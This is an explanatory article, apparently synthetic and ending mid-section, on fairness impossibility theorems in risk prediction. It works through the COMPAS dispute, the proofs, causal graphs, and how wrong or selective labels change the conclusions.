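# What fairness impossibility theorems assume about how data arise, and how the conclusions change when the assumptions do

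## What do the fairness impossibility theorems say?

Fairness impossibility theorems are about predictors, meaning any score, rule or human judgement that sorts people by how likely they are to have some outcome. Researchers have proposed various statistical criteria for checking whether a predictor works equally well, or gives favourable results equally often, across groups such as races or sexes. The theorems show that, except in a few special cases, no predictor can meet certain pairs of these criteria at once when the outcome is more common in one group than in another. The best known of them first circulated in autumn 2016, after an argument over software that American courts use.

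### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an article, *Machine Bias*, which reported that the tool wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. A companion piece, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, sets out the method. The reporters obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, kept those from before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to the county's criminal records. They counted a person as a reoffender if the records showed a new arrest within two years. COMPAS labels scores of 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high", and ProPublica put the two together as "higher risk". For defendants with two full years of follow-up the counts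 were these:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were arrested again, then compared their COMPAS ratings. Among those who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

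Among people whom COMPAS rated higher-risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, argued that a test which is right in equal proportions for all groups cannot be biased. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016), published in a journal of the federal courts, went further and concluded that ProPublica's report rested on faulty statistics. Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that Flores and colleagues tested COMPAS for a related property, calibration, and that it passed.

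Both sets of percentages come from the same table, and both are correct. In ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, recalled his first reaction: "We thought, can we fix it?" Four groups of scholars, working separately, found that no tool could satisfy everyone.

### The statistics and the criteria

A *positive* is a person who has the outcome in the data, here a new arrest, and a *negative* is a person who does not. The outcome can be bad, as it is here, or good, as in lending, where a positive is often a borrower who repays. The *base rate* of a group, written p, is its share of positives. In the Broward data, the recorded base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

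A yes/no predictor flags some people as likely positives. Its *true positive rate* is the share of positives it flags, and its *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share it misses, so the two add up to 100%. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of negatives it flags. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are positives. "True" in these phrases means only that the prediction agrees with the data, so if the data record arrests, someone who reoffends and escapes arrest counts as a negative.

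Three of the criteria ask for equality in one or more of these numbers:

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of people flagged | 59% | 35% |
| Equalized odds | False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| | True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS clearly fails demographic parity and equalized odds. It nearly satisfies predictive parity, and Chouldechova treats it as passing at this cut-off and higher ones.

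*Calibration* is the counterpart of predictive parity for scores. In Chouldechova's definition, people with the same score must have the outcome equally often whichever group they belong to. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, require slightly more: among people with a score of 0.3, 30% must be positives within each group. The difference is small, because any score that meets the looser definition can be relabelled to meet the stricter one. A calibrated score can still violate predictive parity once a cut-off is applied. Suppose the only scores above the cut-off are 0.6 and 0.9. If one group's flagged members are split evenly between the two scores, 75% of them will be positives, but if the other group's flagged members all score 0.6, only 60% will be.

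Much of the literature uses three other names. *Independence* is demographic parity, which means that the prediction is statistically independent of group. *Separation* is equalized odds, which means that prediction and group are independent among people with the same outcome. *Sufficiency*, the family that includes calibration, means that outcome and group are independent among people with the same score, so knowing someone's group doesn't help predict the outcome once the score is known. For a yes/no predictor, sufficiency requires the share of positive predictions that are correct to be the same in every group, and likewise for negative predictions. Predictive parity is the requirement for positive predictions only.

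Each criterion has an obvious appeal. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if risk scores are not calibrated, a judge has a reason to interpret the same score differently for different groups. If false positive rates differ, mistakes harm innocent members of one group more often. Chouldechova measures that harm with a hypothetical sentencing rule that gives high-risk defendants one penalty and everyone else a lighter one. Among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average penalties then differ by the gap between the two penalties times the gap in false positive rates. If a higher-risk rating meant a year in jail and any other rating meant none, then at the Broward false positive rates, black defendants who did not reoffend would spend about two and a half months longer in jail, on average, than white defendants who did not reoffend.

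Demographic parity makes sense for hiring or university admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but it is harder to defend in court. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) point out in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* that a court could achieve it by jailing women who pose no danger until the proportion jailed matched that of men.

### Why equal predictive value forces unequal error rates

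Chouldechova's theorem follows from counting. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN positives, and the predictor flags pN × (1−FNR) of them. Those correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so every correct flag comes with (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average. Multiply to get the number of wrong flags, divide by the (1−p)N negatives in the group, and N cancels:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

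If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the only term on the right that can differ between them is p/(1−p), the odds of being a positive. Their false positive rates must then differ in proportion to those odds.

Suppose a predictor has a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The first group has a base rate of 50%, so it has 500 positives and 500 negatives. The predictor flags 350 of the positives, and for these to be 70% of all flags, it must flag 500 people in total. The other 150 are wrongly flagged, which is 30% of the negatives. The second group has a base rate of 30%, so the predictor flags 210 of 300 positives and 300 people in total. It wrongly flags 90 of the 700 negatives, or 12.9%. A negative in the first group is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, although the predictor's flags are equally reliable in both groups and it misses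 the same share of positives.

One can check the identity against the Broward counts. For black defendants, the three factors are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, which multiply to 44.8%. For white defendants, they are 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, which multiply to 23.5%. The gap arises because black defendants had higher odds of a recorded new arrest and the tool caught a larger share of the positives among them.

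A designer has some choice about where the inequality falls. Chouldechova calculated that holding black defendants' PPV at the white defendants' 59% and lowering their false positive rate to the white level would make the tool miss around 70% of the black defendants who went on to a new arrest, up from 28%. She leaned towards letting predictive values differ instead. She found that with separate cut-offs for the two groups, the tool could be wrong equally often about both. ProPublica reported that under this version, 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest, as before, while the figure for black defendants rose from 63% to 69%. Being flagged then implies a different likelihood of a new arrest for each group, and a black defendant needs a higher score than a white one to be flagged.

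Berk and colleagues approach the conflict from the other direction, holding the error rates fixed and changing the base rate. In their hypothetical example, 500 of 1,000 women fail on parole. The algorithm flags 300 of the 500 who fail and 200 of the 500 who succeed, so both error rates are 40% and a prediction of failure is right 60% of the time. For the men, they double the number who fail to 1,000, of whom the algorithm flags 600, and keep the figures for those who succeed the same. Both error rates are still 40%, but a prediction of failure is now right 75% of the time, and a prediction of success is wrong 57% of the time, compared with 40% for the women. These differences arise only because a larger share of the men fail, since the algorithm flags the same proportion of failures and the same proportion of successes in both groups.

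### The same conflict for risk scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to yes/no flags, while Kleinberg and colleagues consider scores between 0 and 1 and replace equal error rates with two conditions on average scores. *Balance for the positive class* means that positives have the same average score in both groups, and *balance for the negative class* means the same for negatives. These conditions are weak, since two groups can have the same average score even when their scores are spread quite differently.

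Their proof needs only a few lines. Let x be the average score of positives and y the average score of negatives. Calibration within a group means that among people with any given score, the share of positives equals the score. Adding up over all scores, the total of a group's scores equals its number of positives, so the group's average score is p. That average is also a weighted mixture of x and y, which gives

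p·x + (1−p)·y = p

or, rearranged, y = p/(1−p) × (1−x). The odds of being a positive appear again, in the same place as in Chouldechova's identity. If positives average 0.6, negatives must average 0.4 in a group with a base rate of 50% and about 0.17 in a group with a base rate of 30%. For two groups with different odds to share both x and y, the factor 1−x has to be zero. So x = 1 and y = 0: every positive scores 1, every negative scores 0, and the predictor never errs.

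Calibration and the two balance conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Even when base rates are equal, a given score may not meet all three conditions. A score that assigns everyone the common base rate always meets them, but a judge can't use it to distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conflict remains even when the predictor knows the exact share of positives among people with each combination of recorded features, so poor modelling is not the cause. They place no limit on how the scores are produced, which means the result applies to a panel of human experts as much as to software. Relaxing the conditions slightly does not remove the conflict either, since they also prove an approximate version of the theorem.

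### Three pairs, with different exceptions

Three families of fairness criteria form three pairs, and the conditions under which both criteria can be met differ from pair to pair. People often quote the results as one theorem, which hides these differences.

**Equalized odds and predictive parity** can both hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, when predictive parity covers negative as well as positive decisions. The exceptions are the same for calibrated scores, by the proof above. If predictive parity covers only positive decisions, both criteria can also hold when a predictor makes no false positives. For example, suppose a fraud detector flags only cases it can establish beyond doubt and finds 40% of the fraud in each group. Its PPV is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, whatever the base rates. But among the people it doesn't flag, fraud is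 more common in the group with the higher base rate.

**Demographic parity and equalized odds** can both hold only if base rates are equal across groups or the predictor is unrelated to the outcome. The share of a group that gets flagged is p × TPR + (1−p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. Equalized odds requires TPR and FPR to be the same across groups. If p differs, the flagged shares can then match only when TPR equals FPR, meaning the predictor flags positives and negatives equally often. Even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity when base rates differ, because it flags exactly the positives and so flags a larger share of the group with the higher base rate.

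Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) give a numerical example of such a case in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. A bank preselects mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 2,000 would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 would. From each group, it selects 30% of those who would repay on time and 30% of those who would not. The selection satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, but it is no better than random, since 33% of the selected experienced workers and 10% of the selected young workers repay, the same as the base rates. This matters in practice because many legal and professional frameworks rely on demographic parity, which can be measured without knowing anyone's outcome. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking the base rates before enforcing it.

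This result also depends on the outcome having only two values. Suppose the outcome is no offence, a minor offence or a serious one, and a predictor flags 20%, 50% and 80% of people in those classes, regardless of group. If everyone in one group commits a minor offence, and the other group divides evenly between no offence and a serious one, the predictor flags half of each group. It then satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, even though it is informative and the groups have different distributions of outcomes.

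**Demographic parity and sufficiency** can both hold only if the groups have equal base rates. The average of a calibrated score in each group equals that group's base rate, p. Demographic parity requires the scores to have the same distribution in both groups, and therefore the same average, so the two values of p must be equal. This is true even for a perfect predictor or a useless one.

Predictive parity cannot replace sufficiency here. If a classifier flags 20 of every 100 people in each group and is right about 14 of them, both groups have the same flagged share and the same PPV, 70%. But if the base rates are 50% and 30%, 36 of the 80 unflagged people in the first group are positives, compared with 16 of 80 in the second. An unflagged person's chance of the outcome is therefore 45% in the first group and 20% in the second, and sufficiency requires these to be equal.

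### Data-generating processes and causal graphs

These results hold for any table of groups, predictions and outcomes, however it arose. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they assume no particular process behind the data. But drawing a practical lesson from a difference in base rates requires asking what produced it. The *data-generating process* is the chain of real-world steps that ends in a dataset: how people behave, what officials measure, whom the records include, and what decisions others have already made about those people.

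Police work is one of those steps in Broward County, because an offence is recorded as a positive only if it leads to an arrest. Chouldechova raises this objection to her own analysis, citing FBI figures that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the people recorded in her data as not reoffending may well have done so.

Researchers often draw such a process as a *causal graph*. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. Suppose that the neighbourhood a person lives in affects how heavily police patrol around them, and that patrols affect the chance of an arrest:

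neighbourhood → patrols → arrest

Neighbourhood and arrest will then usually be associated in the data. But among people who live under the same level of patrolling, neighbourhood carries no further information about arrest if the graph is complete. Holding a variable fixed like this is called *conditioning* on it, and here it *blocks* the path between neighbourhood and arrest. Conditioning on a common cause also blocks the path through it. If age affects both employment and arrest (employment ← age → arrest), the two will be associated even though neither affects the other, and conditioning on age removes the association.

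With a common effect the rule is reversed. Imagine a bank that approves anyone who has either a high income or a long credit history, and suppose the two are unrelated among applicants:

income → approval ← credit history

This path is blocked unless the analyst conditions on approval. Among approved borrowers, a person with a low income must have a long credit history, since nothing else could have got them the loan, so two unrelated traits become negatively associated. Statisticians call a variable like approval, which is a common effect of two others, a *collider*. Colliders cause trouble because a dataset often contains only people who have passed some selection, in which case the analyst has conditioned on a collider without deciding to.

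Together, these rules let us read statistical independences off a graph. Two variables are independent given the variables we condition on if every path between them is blocked. A path is blocked if we condition on a common cause or the middle variable of a chain along it, or if it contains a collider and we condition on neither the collider nor anything it affects. We can add a predictor to the graph like any other variable, with arrows from its inputs. Demographic parity, equalized odds and sufficiency each require two variables to be independent, in some cases given a third, so the graph can show which of them the data-generating process guarantees.

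Inferring a graph from data is harder than inferring independences from a graph. Two variables connected by an open path can still be independent, because influences along separate paths can cancel. Different graphs can also imply the same independences. In both the chain through patrols and the fork through age, the outer two variables are associated until we condition on the middle one, so we cannot use a test of independence to determine which way the arrows point.

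## Where do assumptions about the data enter?

The theorems hold for any table of groups, labels and predictions, so the proofs don't depend on what the labels mean. Every step would still be valid if the heading "new arrest" in the Broward table were changed to "owns a bicycle".

The table's headings matter when someone uses it to draw a conclusion about people. The table shows that COMPAS rated 45% of the black defendants who had no new arrest as higher risk. Concluding that the tool mistook those people for future criminals also requires assuming that they committed no further crimes. Similarly, the theorem shows that an imperfect tool cannot meet both sides' criteria for arrests in Broward County. Whether courts must therefore be unfair to somebody depends on what an arrest stands for, who appears in the records, and whether a court should act on the gap between the groups at all.

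### Four assumptions

People who go from the theorem to a verdict usually rely on four assumptions, often without stating them:

1. The recorded label is the true outcome.
2. The people in the data are the people whom the predictor will judge.
3. The classifier does not change the base rates.
4. Decisions should take the difference between the groups as given.

The assumption about labels matters most if police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other. Chouldechova warns that this could make tests of fairness misleading. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, and that police arrest 75% of the offenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded base rates are 30% and 20%, so the theorem applies when the criteria are measured using arrests. But the true base rates are both 40%, so the theorem does not rule out a tool that meets all the criteria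 when they are measured using actual reoffending.

This also happens in lending. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of lenders who count only loans repaid to formal banks. Immigrant communities have historically used informal lending more, so these records understate how reliably their members repay. Labels that people assign by hand have a similar weakness. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats human labelling as a form of measurement, in which each label reflects both the property of interest and the labeller's circumstances and judgement.

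The assumption about who is in the data fails whenever an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. Imagine a bank that lends to 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 300 of 1,000 from another, and 90% of the borrowers in each group repay. The base rates in the bank's records are equal, so the criteria don't conflict there. But nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. If none of them would have, the base rates among all applicants are 54% and 27%, and if all of them would have, the rates are 94% and 97%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states that without assumptions about the selection, the observed data are compatible with any pattern of unobserved outcomes. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, points out that most traditional methods nevertheless treat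 their training data as a random sample of the cases the system will be used on.

Selection also happens before the decision that the tool informs. People enter a court's data because an officer arrested them, and a bank's data because they applied, perhaps after the bank sent them an offer. As Mitchell and colleagues note, a model can meet a fairness criterion among the people it scores even if the process that selected those people was unfair.

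Base rates can change in response to a classifier. Suppose a tax office uses one to choose whom to audit. If people in a heavily audited trade learn of this and start declaring their full income, the evasion rate that justified the audits falls. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) describe fixed group behaviour as a key modelling assumption of the impossibility results, but they add that dropping this assumption does not contradict the results. The arithmetic still holds at whatever base rates emerge.

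Whether to take a group difference as given is a question of values, unlike the factual questions of whether labels are accurate, samples are representative and behaviour is fixed. Mitchell and colleagues ask the reader to suppose that we could measure crime perfectly. Crime rates would still reflect social conditions, including how the law defines crime. A person could accept the data as accurate and still object to a court that holds a group difference in crime rates against individual defendants.

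### Choices that come before the table

Mitchell and colleagues also describe choices that designers make before anyone computes an error rate, such as which outcome to predict and which actions to treat as available. A pretrial tool typically predicts arrests and missed court dates, but a judge might also consider whether a defendant looks after children. Papers on pretrial tools usually consider only release or detention, but a court could also send text-message reminders, pay for childcare or help with transport.

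The choice of actions can change the base rate. Pretrial tools usually predict what will happen if the court simply releases someone. A defendant who would then miss a hearing because they can't afford the bus fare counts as a positive, but may become a negative if the court provides a travel allowance. If such defendants are more common in one group, part of the difference in base rates depends on what the court is willing to offer.

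Some choices about measurement are moral ones. Mitchell and colleagues mention a pretrial tool whose designers chose to ignore missed court dates older than a certain age, and American credit reports, which drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years. Both rules reflect a view about how long a person's past should count against them, and neither corrects an error in the data.

Judging a system by its error rates requires further assumptions about how individual decisions can be combined. The first is that each decision can be evaluated separately, although refusing a loan to one member of a family may affect whether another can repay. The second is that every mistake has the same weight. Refusing a loan for education probably does more harm than refusing one of the same size for a holiday home, so two groups with equal false positive rates may not suffer equally. The third is that all the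 decisions can be evaluated as a single batch, which leaves out any effect of earlier decisions on later behaviour.

Designers must also decide which groups to compare. Mitchell and colleagues describe American lawsuits in which black women could not prove sex discrimination, because white women were not affected, or race discrimination, because black men were not affected. Differences in base rates can likewise disappear when groups are combined. Suppose the outcome occurs in 40% of black women, 60% of black men, 60% of white women and 40% of white men, and the four groups are the same size. The base rate is then 50% for each race and each sex. The theorems rule out nothing when only races or only sexes are compared, but they apply to the four groups because their base rates differ.

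### Two opposed axioms

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, offer a formal way to state assumptions about data. They distinguish three spaces:

- The *construct space* contains the qualities on which a decision-maker would ideally base the decision, such as an applicant's perseverance.
- The *observed space* contains what the decision-maker can measure, such as a score on a questionnaire about perseverance.
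- The *decision space* contains the possible results, such as admission or rejection, or a predicted grade.

Each space has a distance between people. In the construct space, this distance correctly reflects how alike two people are for the task. Under the paper's definitions, a decision process is *fair* if people who are close together in the construct space receive decisions that are close together. It is *non-discriminatory* if it shifts whole groups relative to each other no more than it shifts people within a group between the construct space and the decision.

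Nobody can observe the construct space, so a designer has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues formulate two axioms that they find, mostly unstated, in earlier work. *What you see is what you get* holds that the distance between any two people is nearly the same in the observed space as in the construct space. *We're all equal* holds that the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space. They measure the difference between two groups by how far, on average, the members of one would have to move to match the distribution of the other.

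Suppose a college awards scholarships on the basis of a test, at $100 for each point. Group A averages 70 points and group B averages 60, with the same spread. If the test is accurate, group B really is 10 points behind in ability, and the first axiom holds. If the groups are equally able and the test understates group B's ability by 10 points, the second axiom holds. (Friedler and colleagues cite research which found that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, function differently for African-American students.)

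The college could base awards on the score alone, which is an *individual fairness mechanism*: people with similar data get similar results. Or it could add 10 points to every score in group B, so that both groups receive the same distribution of awards. That is a *group fairness mechanism*, and demographic parity is the usual example of its aim. The results for two applicants of equal ability, one from each group, are these:

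| | Awards based on score alone | 10 points added for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Test is accurate | Equal awards | B's applicant gets $1,000 more |
| Test understates group B by 10 points | B's applicant gets $1,000 less | Equal awards |

Friedler and colleagues prove general versions of the two favourable results. Under "what you see is what you get", an individual fairness mechanism guarantees fairness, and the proof adds up the errors from each step. For example, if the test distorts the difference between any two applicants by at most 2 points, and the award formula adds a distortion equivalent to at most 1 more, two applicants of equal ability receive awards at most $300 apart. Under "we're all equal", a group fairness mechanism guarantees non-discrimination, however badly the measurements distort the construct, because groups that are equal in the construct also end up equal in the decisions.

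Even with accurate data, a yes/no decision is unfair by their definition if applicants' scores lie close together around the cut-off, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of it receive opposite answers. The argument fails if the cut-off falls in a wide gap between scores, since it then separates no similar applicants.

Structural bias, Friedler and colleagues' term for measurement that distorts groups relative to each other, can occur even when the groups differ, because the test could exaggerate a real difference. If group B is truly 4 points behind and the test shows 10, awards based on the score alone give B's applicants $600 too little, and adding 10 points gives them $400 too much. The right correction is 6 points, but the college can work that out only if it knows the size of the bias. Friedler and colleagues show that both mechanisms discriminate in such a case, though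 against different groups. They argue that in practice designers often assume the groups are equal because they suspect bias but cannot measure it.

### Why the data cannot settle it

The college's files contain the same scores for the same people in every version of this example, so no calculation on them can show whether the test is accurate. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, make the same point about arrests and reoffending. The true reoffending rate is usually unmeasurable, so anyone who wants to reason about it has to assume a worldview.

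Observed data can still show that at least one of the two axioms is false, but not which one. If measurements are accurate and the groups are equal, the measurements should not differ between them. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) notes that the axioms contradict each other when the observed data differ between groups.

Progress requires information or assumptions from outside the table, and these can be demanding. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) presents a method meant to recover the decision each person deserved from the one they received. The method assumes that unfair decisions run in only one direction within each group. It also needs an additional variable that is related to the deserved decision but, once group, deserved decision and the other recorded characteristics are known, is unrelated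 to the received one. A researcher has to defend both conditions with knowledge of how the decisions were made.

"We're all equal" can also be read as a choice about how to treat groups, which no evidence could refute. Friedler and colleagues allow that a college might accept that groups differ in achievement and still choose to treat them as equal, because the difference comes from things outside the applicants' control, such as the quality of their local school. The mathematics is the same on either reading, but the reason for adopting the axiom is different. A better test could show that two groups differ in ability today, but it couldn't settle whether a college ought to reward that ability or the ability applicants would have had with equal schooling.

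One exception to the impossibility theorems is when base rates are equal, which Mitchell and colleagues identify with the axiom "we're all equal". Someone who believes the axiom holds for true outcomes therefore has no reason to think the criteria conflict for those outcomes, even though they still conflict in the records. But anyone who believes the records are accurate has to accept that the criteria conflict for true outcomes too.

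### An attempt to derive the impossibility from causal graphs

Kilbertus proposes that researchers ask what they are willing to assume about the causal process behind the data, instead of which fairness criterion is right. Saravanakumar (2020), in *The Impossibility Theorem of Machine Fairness*, tries to derive the impossibility itself from causal graphs. The argument assumes that group is associated with outcome and that outcome is associated with prediction. Each association requires an open path in the graph. Saravanakumar then looks for the graphs that satisfy each fairness criterion.

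For demographic parity, the paths from group and prediction must collide at the outcome. A bank might predict repayment from savings habits that are unrelated to group, while group affects repayment in some other way:

group → repayment ← savings habits → prediction

The collider blocks the path between group and prediction, so the prediction is independent of group. Conditioning on repayment opens that path, so the prediction violates equalized odds. Conditioning on the prediction leaves the arrow from group to repayment in place, so the prediction also violates sufficiency.

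For equalized odds, the outcome must lie between group and prediction without being a collider, as when a diagnosis is based on symptoms that depend only on the disease (group → disease → symptoms → prediction). For sufficiency, the prediction must lie between group and outcome, as it would if a pupil's predicted grade determined which class they joined and the class determined their exam result. No single graph fits two of these descriptions, and Saravanakumar concludes that no data-generating process can satisfy two of the criteria.

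The paper swaps the formal definitions of equalized odds and predictive parity. It defines equalized odds as independence of outcome and group given the prediction, and predictive parity as independence of prediction and group given the outcome. The arguments about paths use the standard meanings, so the mistake does not affect the derivation. But anyone who applied the paper's definitions to its graphs would match each graph to the wrong criterion.

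A more serious problem is that the derivation treats every open path as proof of an association. That step requires *faithfulness*, the unstated assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Designers of fair classifiers deliberately make influences cancel, so a common defence of faithfulness, that influences rarely cancel exactly by chance, does not apply. If a bank sets a separate cut-off for each group so that approval rates match, group affects the prediction directly and through income, yet demographic parity holds. This is a counterexample to Saravanakumar's claim that only the collider graph allows demographic parity.

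Ordinary calibrated scores also violate the assumption. Suppose group affects income, only income affects repayment, and a bank gives each applicant a score equal to the share of people with the same income who repay. Among people with the same score, group and repayment are independent, since everyone with a score of 0.8, for example, has an 80% chance of repaying, whatever their group. But the graph implies that group and repayment should still be associated among these people, because the score does not lie on the path from group to repayment.

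For a similar reason, no graph in the paper can represent perfect prediction, although Saravanakumar mentions that the theorem has trivial exceptions. If the prediction always equals the outcome, equalized odds and sufficiency both hold, whatever the base rates. In the graph group → outcome → prediction, conditioning on the prediction does not block the arrow from group to outcome. But when the prediction is perfect, knowing it tells us the outcome, so group gives no further information.

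The graph arguments also rule out combinations of fairness criteria that are possible. Saravanakumar considers outcomes with two values and says that this involves no loss of generality. The path arguments don't depend on the number of values, so they should work equally well for three. But with three values, demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold, as in the earlier example with three classes of offence.

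A narrower result still holds. If the data are faithful to a graph that meets the two premises, at most one of the three criteria is satisfied. The arithmetic requires no such condition, and it identifies the exceptions exactly. Graphs are more useful for working out which criterion a given process will satisfy without tuning. For example, a bank that predicts repayment only from savings habits unrelated to group will satisfy demographic parity however strongly those habits affect repayment, whereas one that equalizes its approval rates with separate cut-offs has to reset them whenever incomes shift in one group.

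## What changes if the recorded labels are wrong for one group?

Suppose again that there are two groups of 1,000 people, and that 400 people in each group reoffend. A classifier flags 75% of those who reoffend and 20% of those who do not. In each group it flags 300 reoffenders and 120 other people, so its PPV is 71.4%. It satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, which the theorems allow because the true base rates are equal.

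Now suppose that police detect half of the reoffenders in group A and 90% of those in group B, whether or not the classifier flagged them. An analyst who has only the police records gets different results:

| | True, both groups | Recorded, group A | Recorded, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Share flagged | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 33.8% | 23.4% |
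| Positive predictive value | 71.4% | 35.7% | 64.3% |

In group A, 150 people whom the classifier flagged went on to reoffend without being caught. The analyst counts them as innocent people who were wrongly flagged. The theorem is true of the records, but it would be misleading to conclude from them that the classifier treats innocent members of group A worse, since it flags exactly 20% of the innocent people in each group.

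When police detect a fixed share of a group's reoffenders, the recorded PPV is the true PPV multiplied by that share. Even a classifier that flagged only reoffenders would therefore have a recorded PPV of 50% in group A. Because group A's figure could not reach group B's 64.3%, a designer who insisted on predictive parity in the records would have to make the flags in group B less reliable. Conversely, a classifier with a recorded PPV of 45% in both groups would look fair, but its true PPV would be 90% in group A and 50% in group B.

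Demographic parity doesn't use outcomes, so errors in the labels can't affect it. The true positive rate is also unaffected here, but because police miss flagged and unflagged reoffenders equally often. Suppose instead that police patrol the neighbourhoods the classifier treats as risky, and that the classifier flagged 180 of the 200 reoffenders they detect in group A. The recorded true positive rate in group A is then 90%. If a designer withdrew flags at random to lower it to group B's 75%, the classifier would flag only 62.5% of group A's actual reoffenders.

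### Could undetected offences explain the COMPAS gaps?

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) used the Broward data to test one reading of the theorems, that COMPAS's unequal error rates result from unequal rearrest rates and would vanish if the groups reoffended equally often. They assumed that the true reoffending rates were equal and that the recorded gap of 12 percentage points came from white defendants who reoffended without being caught. For simplicity, they also assumed no false arrests and complete records for black defendants, though they show how to drop the assumption of complete records.

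In ProPublica's data, the hidden reoffenders would be about 295 people, or 12% of the white defendants. Nobody knows how many of them COMPAS had rated as higher risk, so Fogliato and colleagues calculated the error rates for every possible number. If COMPAS rated 52% of them as higher risk, the same share as for white defendants with a recorded new arrest, the false positive rate for white defendants would fall from 23% to about 16%. The rate for black defendants is 45%, so the gap would grow.

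The gap in false positive rates narrows only if COMPAS rated fewer than about 23% of the hidden reoffenders as higher risk. The gap in false negative rates narrows only if it rated more than about 52% of them as higher risk. The two gaps therefore cannot both narrow, and between those figures both widen. Neither gap can close. The white false positive rate never exceeds 29%, and the white false negative rate never falls below 37%, while the black false negative rate is 28%.

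Assuming that the two groups truly reoffended equally often makes the case against COMPAS stronger, because it removes the defence that the theorem provides. COMPAS rated 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants as higher risk, and correcting the arrest records would not change those figures. If the true reoffending rates were equal, a tool with equal error rates would have flagged equal shares of both groups.

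### Training on biased labels

Wrong labels also affect what a classifier learns. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) asked whether a fairness constraint can correct for this. Their model has an advantaged group and a disadvantaged group, and a positive is a good outcome, as in hiring. Each group has a best classifier, the one that makes the fewest errors on the true labels. The two classifiers accept the same share of their groups, and each person's true label differs from the prediction with the same probability, η, independently of everything else. These assumptions make the true base rates equal.

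The training data then misrepresent the disadvantaged group in two ways:

- **Under-representation.** Each of its positives stays in the data with probability β₊, and each of its negatives with probability β₋.
- **Label bias.** Each positive that remains is relabelled as a negative with probability ν.

Suppose 750 applicants come from the advantaged group and 250 from the disadvantaged group. The best classifier accepts 40% of each, which is 300 and 100 people, and η is 20%. The data include every applicant, but a prejudiced manager has marked 80% of the good workers in the disadvantaged group as bad. Of the 100 people the best classifier would accept from that group, 80 are good workers, but only 16 are labeled good. An algorithm that minimizes errors on these labels will reject everyone in the disadvantaged group.

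Blum and Stangl add the *equal opportunity* constraint, which requires equal true positive rates and is one half of equalized odds. The manager mislabels good workers at random, so the best classifier still has the same recorded true positive rate in both groups, 73%, and meets the constraint. Under this constraint, a classifier that rejects the whole disadvantaged group must also reject the whole advantaged group. Measured against the recorded labels, that would remove 68 errors among the 100 people in the disadvantaged group but add 180 among the 300 in the advantaged group, so the algorithm keeps the best classifier.

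In general, if the disadvantaged group makes up a share r of the population, training with this constraint recovers the best classifier when two conditions hold:

(1−r)(1−2η) + r[(1−η)(1−2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1−r)(1−2η) + r[(1−η)β₋ − η(1−2ν)β₊] > 0

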